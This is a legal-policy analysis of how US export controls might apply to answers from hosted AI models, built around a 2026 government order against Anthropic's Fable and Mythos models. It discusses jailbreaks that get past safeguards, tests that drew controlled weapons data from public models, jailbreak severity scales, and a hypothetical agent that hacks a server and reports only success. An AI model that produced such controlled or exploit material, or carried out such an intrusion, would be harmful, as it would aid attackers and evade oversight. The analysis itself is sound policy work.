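Even if using a hosted model is not an export, sending its answers abroad might be. A customer in Toronto never receives a copy of Fable, but the text she receives leaves the United States. BIS left this possibility open in its 2014 opinion on online software. Rozenshtein raised it again after the June order and suggested that answers useful for a cyberattack are arguably "information necessary" to develop or use items the EAR already cover.

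This theory avoids the dispute over what counts as a release, because the provider plainly reveals each answer to the person who asked for it. But Commerce did not rely on it in June. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter targeted the two models as a whole and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. The answers the letter blocked did not exist yet, and BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release. The theory could support requiring a licence for particular answers, but it is a poor basis for switching off a model.

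### Why the author doesn't matter

The EAR defines technology by what the information is for. The definition, as reprinted in DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export control office, does not mention who or what produced the information. Just Security interprets the ITAR's definition of technical data the same way. A schematic of a missile guidance system is equally useful to an adversary whether it comes from a leaked file or a chatbot, so exempting machine-generated schematics would make little sense.

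Under a note to the EAR definition of technology, BIS treats an existing item with a modified design as a new item, and information about the new design as technology for developing or producing it. This matters more for AI models than for most exporters. Suppose a user asks a model, over twenty messages, to make an uncontrolled machine tool more and more precise until its design meets a control-list entry. The user may end up with controlled technology without having asked for it in any single message.

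Most of a model's answers raise no export-control issue. In its 2016 rule on definitions, BIS added a note that information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, which excludes poems and translated menus. Information that does meet the definition usually falls under a control-list entry only if it is "required" for a listed item, a limit set out in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*.

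The theory also applies to answers that stay inside an AI company. An article in Lawfare considers firms that test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons. Information needed to develop or produce controlled pathogens and toxins is technology under the EAR, so a tester who gets a model to write it may need BIS's permission before showing the result to a foreign colleague. Just Security adds that staff often use internal versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones. It recommends that companies log what staff ask the models, screen personnel and restrict access, under "technology control plans" like those universities and defence contractors already use. An employer can carry out such plans because it knows who its employees are.

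Lawyers in other countries have noticed the same problem. *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls*, by the Canadian law firm Lavery, warns that a model trained on controlled technical data may repeat or combine that data in its answers. The English barristers' chambers 3PB describes models trained on a company's own designs that could inadvertently generate output relevant to weapons.

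### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, tested whether public models could already produce controlled military information. It asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons on the US Munitions List. It assessed the answers with help from an ITAR specialist who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items were covered by the regulations. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

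The testers asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, so a determined adversary would probably get more. But nobody tested the answers by building anything from them. Errors would matter legally as well as practically, because a wrong instruction is arguably not "necessary" for making anything. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the ITAR. This was sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the specialist's judgement, which was itself a prediction of how the State Department would rule.

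"At least one category" is also a low threshold, since a model that failed in every other category would still meet it. The institute describes the tests as a proof of concept. They are good evidence that models can produce controlled data in reply to a plain request, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Answers assembled from public sources

A provider's obvious defence is that its model learned mostly from public text, and both the EAR and the ITAR exclude public information. BIS interprets the EAR exclusion generously. When it revised the definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a loophole, because a website could be obscure and a post could be brief. BIS kept the wording, and said that copyright was irrelevant and that other laws dealt with people who post material that isn't theirs. An answer that repeats a method from a little-known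 public web page is therefore outside the EAR. The same is presumably true if the model rephrases the method, since the exclusion covers the information, not a particular text.

The harder case is an answer that no single source contains. Suppose a model takes a material from one journal article, a temperature from another and a sequence of steps from a patent, and combines them into a procedure for making a listed component. Anyone may export each fact separately, but the selection and order may appear nowhere else and may be what the recipient couldn't work out. Just Security argues that such a synthesis can be new controlled information.

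The wording of the EAR's exclusion for published information supports this argument, because it covers technology that someone has made available to the public, and nobody has made this procedure available. However, the exclusion has no express rule for compilations like the one in Executive Order 13526, which lets officials classify a set of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. BIS would therefore have to argue that the procedure is new information and not just a collection of old information.

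That argument seems right for a design that solves a problem none of the sources solved, but wrong for a summary of ten published articles. Many of the answers that worry officials probably fall between these cases. To classify one, someone would have to know the published literature well enough to tell what the model had added.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has faced similar questions about human experts. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011) contains its answers to hypothetical exporters. One sold clients handbooks on designing chip factories for about $15,000 each. BIS said the handbooks were subject to the EAR because the price exceeded the cost of reproducing and distributing them. It told another that know-how acquired in the United States was exported when applied in a laboratory in China. Both experts had presumably learned much from textbooks, but BIS did not treat that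 as a reason to exempt them.

The current exclusion, in the eCFR, does not depend on price, and it lists subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. A provider could argue that its service is such a subscription, because anyone can sign up and ask the same question. Just Security replies that a response to one prompt is individual content for one recipient. That is more convincing, because every subscriber to a journal gets the same article, while the next person to ask a model the same question may get a different answer or a refusal.

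BIS also wrote in 2011 that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. On that reasoning, a provider could take an answer outside the EAR by posting it on an open website while sending it to the user. Publishing the answer would be much worse for security than sending it privately. The 2015 proposal on intrusion software had the same defect.

### Who the exporter would be

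The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". A user abroad is the recipient, so they can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the provider, which decides who gets an account and what safeguards the model has. The ITAR don't define "exporter" but appear to use it for someone with the same kind of control.

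This is the best reading when one company builds the model, runs it and deals directly with the user. It is less clear when another business stands between that company and the user, as Legion LegalTech did. If Anthropic sends an answer to Legion's server in California and Legion forwards it to a developer in Canada, Legion has decided to send the answer out of the country. If the answer goes straight from Anthropic to the developer, Anthropic is probably the exporter, even though it may know only that the account belongs to a California company.

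Civil liability is strict, so a provider can violate the rules without knowing that an answer was controlled, or even that the answer existed. According to Just Security, the provider may still be responsible if a user jailbreaks the model. For criminal liability, prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation.

Strict liability could make a large provider liable for an absurd number of violations. Suppose a company answers a billion requests a day and its safeguards let through one controlled answer per million requests. That would be about a thousand unlicensed exports a day, each with a maximum civil penalty of more than $300,000. BIS would not pursue them all, and it usually reduces penalties for exporters with serious compliance programmes. But the provider would be breaking the law every day and relying on officials not to enforce it, which would give those officials considerable power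 over the company.

The Just Security article acknowledges that perfect compliance is probably impossible, and cites research in which professional testers got past models' safeguards more than 70% of the time. It argues that officials should expect more of providers where the technology is most sensitive and be more flexible about ordinary dual-use information. When the article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs.

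### A request to exploit a known flaw

Suppose a user in Singapore asks a hosted American model how to exploit a flaw in a mail server. The manufacturer has announced the flaw and released a fix, but nobody has published a way to exploit it. The model returns a description of the flaw, an explanation of how to write code that exploits it, and a working exploit. Assume that sending the answer is an export and that the provider is the exporter.

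The three parts of the answer fall under different rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). BIS does not control information about the discovery of a flaw, so the description needs no licence. The exploit is intrusion software, which no entry covers by itself, and BIS treats it as EAR99. The explanation is controlled under entry 4E001.c because it is technology for the development of intrusion software.

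*Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from SLAC, a research laboratory at Stanford, defines "development" as every stage before serial production, including design research and analysis, so even early advice on how to approach the exploit could count. The word "required" narrows most technology entries, but it is unlikely to help the provider here because the General Technology Note applies it to technology for items on the control list, and intrusion software is not on the list.

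So the provider could send a working exploit without a licence but might need one for the paragraphs that explain it. Wassenaar's members were not thinking of a service that writes a new exploit for each customer when they left malware off the list. The result is even stranger if the model carries out the attack itself. BIS says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the EAR do not control services. An AI agent could break into the mail server from a data centre in Virginia and tell the user only that it had succeeded. That would probably be a crime under computer-misuse law, but the agent's report would contain no controlled technology.

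The published exclusion does not cover the explanation because the method of exploiting the flaw is not public, even though the flaw itself is. If a researcher had already posted the same method online, the explanation would be outside the EAR. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, technology under 4E001.c needs a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exclusion or exception applies.

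The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would apply only if the user had some responsibility for the repair. BIS's examples include network administrators, software developers, incident response teams and organisers of bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. An administrator who runs the mail server and wants to confirm that the fix works would probably qualify, but a student curious about how the exploit works would not. The explanation to the administrator would then become EAR99, although the catch-all rules described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would still apply.

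The student might still get the explanation under License Exception ACE. Singapore is not in Country Group D, so ACE covers private and government users there, unless the provider has reason to know they plan an unauthorised attack. If the student moved to China, ACE would cover him only for disclosure or incident response. If he stayed in Singapore but was acting for a Chinese government agency, ACE would not apply.

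The eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* defines government users to include phone companies, internet providers, airlines and ports if a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. But banks and hospitals keep their favourable treatment even if the state owns them. The provider might therefore have to find out who owns a user's employer before the model explains a bug to that user.

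| Fact about the user | What it decides | What the provider usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user responsible for fixing the flaw? | Whether the disclosure exclusion applies | The user's own statement, if there is one |
| Where is the user? | Which of ACE's country limits apply | An internet address, which the user can disguise |
| Does the user act for a government or a company it partly owns? | Whether ACE is available for Group D countries | Perhaps an email address or billing name |
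| Has the server's owner agreed to the test? | Whether ACE is available at all | The user's word |

An administrator and an intruder could send the same prompt. BIS's guidance shows that the need for a licence can depend on who the recipients are. In one example, a security professional plans to train a partner company's staff in a Group D country, and she needs a licence because a few local officials and their consultants may attend. She knows they may attend only because the partner told her. A company that answers strangers' questions online usually has nobody to tell it who is asking.

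Safety classifiers might give the provider some of the missing knowledge. If a classifier marks a request as a likely attack and the model answers it anyway, the provider will find it hard to claim that it had no reason to know. A provider that did not check requests would have less evidence against it, but it would not necessarily be safer, because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

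In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to post encryption source code on the internet, although anyone could export a printed book containing the same code. Two academics challenged the requirement under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. BIS rules still distinguished between print and electronic copies in 2016.

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program he wanted to publish. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel objected to the officials' almost unlimited discretion and the lack of prompt court review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding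 precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary speech, because code can make a computer do things. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

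A model's explanation of a flaw looks more like ordinary speech than source code does, but it is less obvious whose speech it is. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think the First Amendment may give models' outputs some protection. The provider could claim a right to communicate the answer, and an American user a right to receive it. The user in Singapore probably has no claim of his own, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A rule requiring a licence for each answer would also resemble the system the panel rejected in Bernstein's case, particularly because ECRA shields most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

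The government would reply that it is regulating what an answer does, not the ideas in it. BIS already takes this approach to computer files for making guns, which lose the exclusion for published information only if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine that will produce the weapon. The same reasoning would support a control on a working exploit, but it is much weaker for an explanation that a person has to understand and turn into code. Entry 4E001.c fits the First Amendment badly because it controls the explanation and leaves out the exploit.

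Courts have sometimes allowed restrictions on instructions in plain English too. In 1997, the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, which an AI company would not do. In 2010, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on resolving disputes peacefully. The ban covered only people who knew which group they were dealing with. The decision gives the government a fairly strong argument for forbidding a provider to advise a customer it knows is a foreign intelligence agency, but a much weaker one for restricting what the provider can tell all foreigners about a subject.

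### The Berman Amendment

Congress has also protected some exports of information by statute. The Berman Amendment, part of IEEPA, protects "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. Legion argued in its lawsuit over the June order that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

Harvard Law Review calls this view arguable, but the amendment limits IEEPA, not ECRA, the statute Lutnick cited. Legion could have pointed out that the Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes cites both statutes. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that created ACE, lists IEEPA among its legal authorities. That probably would not have been enough, since a court could uphold the order under ECRA alone.

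A second difficulty is that Treasury interprets the amendment as exempting only materials that already exist when the transaction takes place. A novel on a bookseller's shelf meets that test, but a model writes its answer after the customer asks for it. Although the model itself existed before the request, the customer never receives it. Legion dropped its case before a judge could decide whether Treasury's test makes sense for answers a model writes on request.

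## Can a rule single out dangerous output without catching ordinary work?

The 2013 control covered tools "specially designed" to work with intrusion software. That wording suits a spyware console, which is built for a single purpose, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 for nearly any task. The phrase covers no general model if it means that hacking is the main purpose, but it covers every model that writes good code if it means only that the design makes hacking possible.

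SIPRI suggests looking for a developer's intentions in the training data, because people select and label data with a goal in mind. That could work for a model trained on labelled pictures of tanks. But SIPRI accepts that some models are meant for many uses and may still end up in military systems. It also thinks controlling all transfers of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

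The Bureau of Industry and Security has defined at least one AI product narrowly. Its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) listed software for training a neural network to find objects in images such as satellite photographs. The entry applied only to software that let users mark examples of an object, evened out differences in scale, colour and rotation between those examples, trained the network on them, and used the trained network to find more. A manufacturer could check its product against those four criteria. No such list would separate Fable from other chatbots, because users can ask almost any model to do almost anything, and models differ mainly in how well they do it.

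### A request to fix a crash

A new rule would have to draw the line somewhere else. Suppose the developer in Jakarta pastes in the code of her file-unpacking program, says that it crashes, and asks a hosted American model to fix it, without mentioning security. The crash comes from a memory error that an attacker could exploit, so a real fix has to correct that error, and a good answer explains what it was. Her users are still running the old version, and anyone who reads the answer learns how it is vulnerable.

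This is close to the method in Amazon's report, as Anthropic first described it. There are five main ways to decide whether the answer needs a licence.

| What the rule depends on | Existing example | Who has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | The letter of 12 June | The official who picks the names |
| The model's score on a test | "Covered frontier models" | An agency that can run the test |
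| The kind of answer | The intrusion-software entries | Whoever reads the answer, in practice usually a classifier |
| What the answer adds to existing tools | Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale | Someone who can try the same request on other models |
| The user and the purpose | The military-intelligence rule | The provider, from what it knows about the customer |

### Naming the model

A list of model names is easy to write and obey. But the developer would need permission to have Fable fix her program, though she could get the same fix from a rival without it. The list also would not cover a more capable successor until an official added it.

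Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order arbitrary because it did not rest on formal testing or agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous. Without such thresholds, officials have to decide about each new model separately. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is already happening. It cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, after the limited release officials had requested. It also warns that a president could hold back one company's model and let a favoured competitor release its own. The article gives no example, but a court or a rival company would find such favouritism hard to prove without public criteria to compare the decision with.

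### Measuring what the model can do

A threshold would at least treat equally capable models alike. President Trump's order of 2 June used one for its voluntary review. According to the White House text, the National Security Agency (NSA) picks covered frontier models by testing only for "advanced cyber capabilities", not for capabilities in biology or chemistry.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the test is classified. Officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Some secrecy may be justified, since a published test could show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most, but companies that haven't seen the threshold can't plan around it.

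The White House went over the finished framework with a group of companies on 4 August. Three sources told Axios that it did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Nolan (2026) relays reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The plan reportedly exempts "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

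The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that there was still no public answer as to which models the framework covers.

If the reports are right, a model could drop out of the framework when a better one appears, because the definition relies on the relative term "state of the art." The older model would still be just as useful to an attacker.

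The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, serve as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment could catch errors in the test without making the test public.

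Better testing would not help the developer in Jakarta, though. If BIS used the threshold for export licensing, it would restrict everything that a model above the threshold produces, including her fix, and nothing from a model just below it. Officials would also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so they would presumably score the same without safeguards. They would score differently with safeguards, but the results could change whenever someone found a new jailbreak.

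### Describing the answer

Current US rules already make one distinction based on content, between describing a flaw and explaining how to exploit it. Neither the developer's fix nor the explanation of her error therefore needs a licence.

This gives the right result in her case, but it could miss an attack split between two models. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a security patch. An attacker could ask one model for an innocent-looking repair that reveals the flaw, then ask a second model for the exploit. Anthropic's tests in June suggest that the second model does not need to be strong.

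Anthropic uses a more detailed scheme for Fable's classifiers, with four categories of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".
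- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing flaws that are simple or already known.

The crash could fall into any of the last three categories. If the memory error is simple, fixing it is benign. If the error is harder to find but other models can find it, the work is low-risk. If only Fable can find it, Anthropic calls the work "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and aims to block it. Nobody can know which category applies until a model has found the error. Even then, the answer alone isn't enough to classify the work, because "high-uplift" depends on what other models can do.

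Categories also overlap, which would be awkward in a licensing rule. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, although an analyst may need to get a damaged sample running to study it. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. A company can revise its categories when customers complain, and Anthropic says it may do so, but BIS would have to amend a regulation.

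### Asking what the answer adds

A rule could instead require a licence only for help that a user could not easily get elsewhere. Export law has long recognised a similar idea, "foreign availability", under which a control makes less sense if buyers can get a comparable item from another country.

The American GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 both matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report. These results suggest that Fable added little for an attacker, but only Kimi's shows foreign availability, because Washington could restrict GPT-5.5 as well.

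Under this rule the developer could get most crashes fixed without a licence. She would need one only if no widely available model could find the error. But those are the errors she is least likely to find herself, and they may be the most valuable to fix before an attacker discovers them.

The rule would also miss the effect of speed and volume. Suppose a model finds a thousand flaws overnight, each of which a weaker model could have found in a week. No single answer is beyond the weaker model, but the attacker now has a thousand flaws to choose from.

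### Asking who wants it, and why

Rules based on end use and end user would restrict the developer only if the provider knew, or had reason to know, that she was working for a restricted organisation or purpose. They could still catch ordinary work, such as a request from a listed company's clerk to fix its payroll software. Their main weakness is that they miss anyone who hides a bad purpose, and a provider can't infer the purpose from a request to fix a crash.

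These rules nevertheless use the right kind of fact. Anthropic writes that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The disclosure exclusion that Wassenaar added in 2017 depends on similar facts.

Governments would also have to agree on which purposes to forbid. SIPRI finds clear international guidance on refusing exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none that settles which other military and security uses of AI deserve strict control. Many governments run their own hacking operations, so they are unlikely to agree to forbid hacking as a purpose altogether.

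### Any sensitive capability, or only added capability?

These choices reflect a dispute about what makes a capability worth controlling. Tech Policy Press distinguishes a capability-based approach, which restricts a model because it can do something sensitive, from an incremental-risk approach, which restricts it only if it materially adds to what an adversary could already do.

The best argument for the capability-based approach is that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model offers something new, they may get it only after an adversary has used the model. The approach is also easier to administer, because an agency can test one model without tracking every other model in the world.

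On the other hand, restricting something that is already available everywhere hurts American companies and their allies but does little to keep it from a determined adversary. Since nearly every advanced model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, a rule based on capabilities also has no obvious limit.

In June both sides argued about added risk, but they were partly addressing different questions. The official who said that no rival exceeded Mythos was comparing whole models, while Anthropic was comparing particular answers, so both could be right.

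The incremental approach seems better for a hosted model. The argument about permanent mistakes is strongest for weights, which nobody can recall after a release. A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, so officials usually have time to gather some evidence before they act. But nobody can recall the answers that users have already received, and releasing a very dangerous answer once may be enough to cause harm.

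The incremental approach is weaker when several companies reach the same level at the same time, because each can argue that its model adds nothing to what the others offer. Officials could address this by judging the leading hosted models as a group, provided that no open-weight model had reached that level.

Tech Policy Press doubts that agencies have the technical capacity to judge added risk, which requires current knowledge of what models around the world can do. Judging a single reported jailbreak is easier. Anthropic checked Amazon's report against other models in less than three weeks, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could presumably do the same, without Anthropic's interest in the result. Tech Policy Press thinks a published standard is still needed to specify which test results lead to which restrictions.

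### The jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard. On 30 June it announced a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

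Anthropic later published a fuller draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill with AI models does an attack still require?
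- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger. They might do so for a narrow technique that revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

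Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in popular software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, when the flaw became public, would have rated as more severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate as CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

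Asking a model to fix faulty code would score very high for ease and discoverability, since it takes no special skill and anyone might think of it. If other models give the same answer, the result is CJS-0 regardless of those scores. If only Fable can find the flaw, the same request could rate as a serious jailbreak. Both results are sensible, but they depend on which other models the assessor tries and how hard the assessor pushes them. A developer assessing its own product has a reason to find a rival model that can match it.

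*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a different scale a few days before Anthropic's announcement. The scale rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain the method. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. The government would then match its response to the risk, from having the developer fix the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access.

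Anthropic's draft does not attach a government response to any level, so Commerce could not have decided whether to send the June letter from the draft alone. Anthropic called it an early draft and asked for criticism. Since the White House has kept its own framework secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials use the scale.

A shared scale also needs a steady supply of reports to score. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's new reporting programme for letting researchers publish their findings and warn other companies. But the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

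### A temporary list entry

If officials settled on a definition, BIS could publish it quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a group of temporary control-list entries, once it had identified the technical features that concern it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created these entries in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) for items, such as emerging technologies, that deserve control but fit no existing entry. The Defense and State Departments must agree to each one. The item must give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons must justify the control. An entry lasts a year. BIS can normally extend it twice if the government has proposed an international control. For any further extension, the head of BIS must find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

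These temporary controls can last three years or more. The United States planned to propose the 2020 entry for image-analysis software to Wassenaar, and BIS later extended the entry until at least January 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*.

An entry of this kind would improve on the June letter because other developers could read it, two more departments would have to approve it, and it would expire unless BIS renewed it. But exporters couldn't use BIS's normal appeals process to challenge it. It would also require a licence for every country except Canada, and the only automatic exception would be for the US government's own use. Unless BIS added more exceptions, a hospital in London and a company in Shanghai would both need a licence.

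BIS would still have to choose what to describe. Its rules allow an entry to identify an item by model number or by a broader description. A threshold based on the NSA's classified test could not appear in a public regulation, so BIS might list models by name. It could instead use 0E521, the entry for technology, to describe a kind of answer, such as methods for exploiting unknown flaws in power-plant controllers. That would be much narrower than the June letter, but someone would still have to recognise those methods in a model's answers. No list entry can determine whether using a hosted model is an export.

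### Biology and chemistry

Biological and chemical content is easier to define than exploits in one respect. Control lists name particular pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and describe the equipment for producing them, so a rule about answers can refer to those names. If an answer explains how to produce a listed toxin, officials can ask whether the information is "required" to make it. Exploits are harder to list in advance because they may depend on newly discovered flaws.

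Harmless and harmful requests are also easier to separate in biology than in software, at least at the extremes. A doctor can treat anthrax without knowing how to produce it in quantity, but a programmer has to change the flawed code to repair it. Biological information also tends to stay dangerous for longer. The details of a software flaw lose most of their value to an attacker once users have installed a fix, whereas a method for making a toxin still works after the authorities learn about it.

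The advantage is smaller in less extreme cases. Vaccine researchers have to grow dangerous organisms, and many laboratory methods work equally well on harmless and listed microbes. A user could ask about a harmless relative of a listed pathogen and apply the answer to the real one. A list of names would also miss an organism that nobody had thought to list, which is a growing concern if models can help design new ones. The catch-all rule for biological weapons would cover such an organism only if the provider knew what the user intended.

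The US government has so far concentrated on the harder subject, in both the 2 June order and the 12 June letter.

### Which lessons of 2013 still hold?

Security researchers objected in 2015 that a rule describing attack techniques would also cover their own work. The objection still holds, and it matters more for hosted models because repairing code is one of their most common uses. Any rule based only on the text of an answer will either let some attackers get useful information or block some ordinary repairs.

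A general model has no single purpose, so drafters can't define it the way Wassenaar's entry for internet-monitoring equipment defined its target. That entry described a whole product and its purpose and drew little controversy, which made this approach seem like another lesson of the 2013 negotiations. But regulators can now do something the drafters of 2013 could not, which is to give the same request to other models and see whether the answer adds anything to theirs. A rule that exempted whatever widely available models can already do would let most of the Jakarta developer's repairs through without anyone asking who she was. It would still catch the rare repair that only the strongest model can make, and someone would have to find out who she was before deciding whether to allow it.

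## What does restricting a hosted model do to defenders?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, security teams lost access to the models, as did any attackers who were using them. Fable stayed off until 1 July. Defenders protested immediately, but nobody appears to have measured how many repairs the shutdown delayed. The safeguard Anthropic added to satisfy the government is a more lasting problem because it also blocks some harmless programming work.

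### What security teams lost

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April with about 50 organisations, which used Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. They had found more than 10,000 serious ones by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla, an early user and the maker of the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single release. An older Anthropic model had helped it find 22 security bugs for an earlier release. Mozilla may also have become better at using such tools, but the increase suggests that a stronger model can help defenders a lot.

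However, the order did not name Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos could still use it after the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which partners could keep it. The two models the order named had been available for only three days, so most teams lost an upgrade they had barely started using.

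Four days after the order, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds. There seems to be no public record of a specific patch that came late, a scan that stopped, or a break-in that either model would have prevented. But companies rarely announce that they fixed a bug late, so this lack of records doesn't prove there was no harm.

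The shutdown may have delayed few repairs because finding flaws was no longer the slowest step. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by late May, and that 97 of those flaws, about 6%, had a patch. He opposed the order, but his figures suggest that many projects already had more reports than they could handle.

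Each report also takes time to check. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source code, all rated high or critical. Anthropic says 90.6% of them were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as their rating. A maintainer who receives a report still has to check whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is, then write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

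AI models can help with those steps too, so losing one could still slow repairs. But developers could have used GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model for most of this work between 12 June and 1 July.

### Allies and foreign employees

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They consider dependence on American models a serious national security risk, though more for the future than the present, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

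Some allied institutions lost only the prospect of access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA was not yet using it because the EU first had to set up suitable safeguards. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get the model.

European banks had been shut out of Mythos even before the June order. Payment Expert (2026) reported in May that the US government had intervened after weeks of talks about giving them access, and that it knew of no European-based members of Glasswing. The June order extended Europe's existing disadvantage to Fable, which anyone could previously have signed up for.

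Peter Swire, a law and cybersecurity scholar who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the United States harms its own security if the operators of its allies' critical infrastructure can't use the best defensive tools.

The order could also have split security teams at American companies. A company could have let a U.S. citizen use Fable but not a Canadian colleague on the same team. Anthropic cut off everyone, so this didn't happen on any large scale.

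The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). No public evidence has emerged that they did, though few people move countries within three weeks of a policy change.

### The experts' letter

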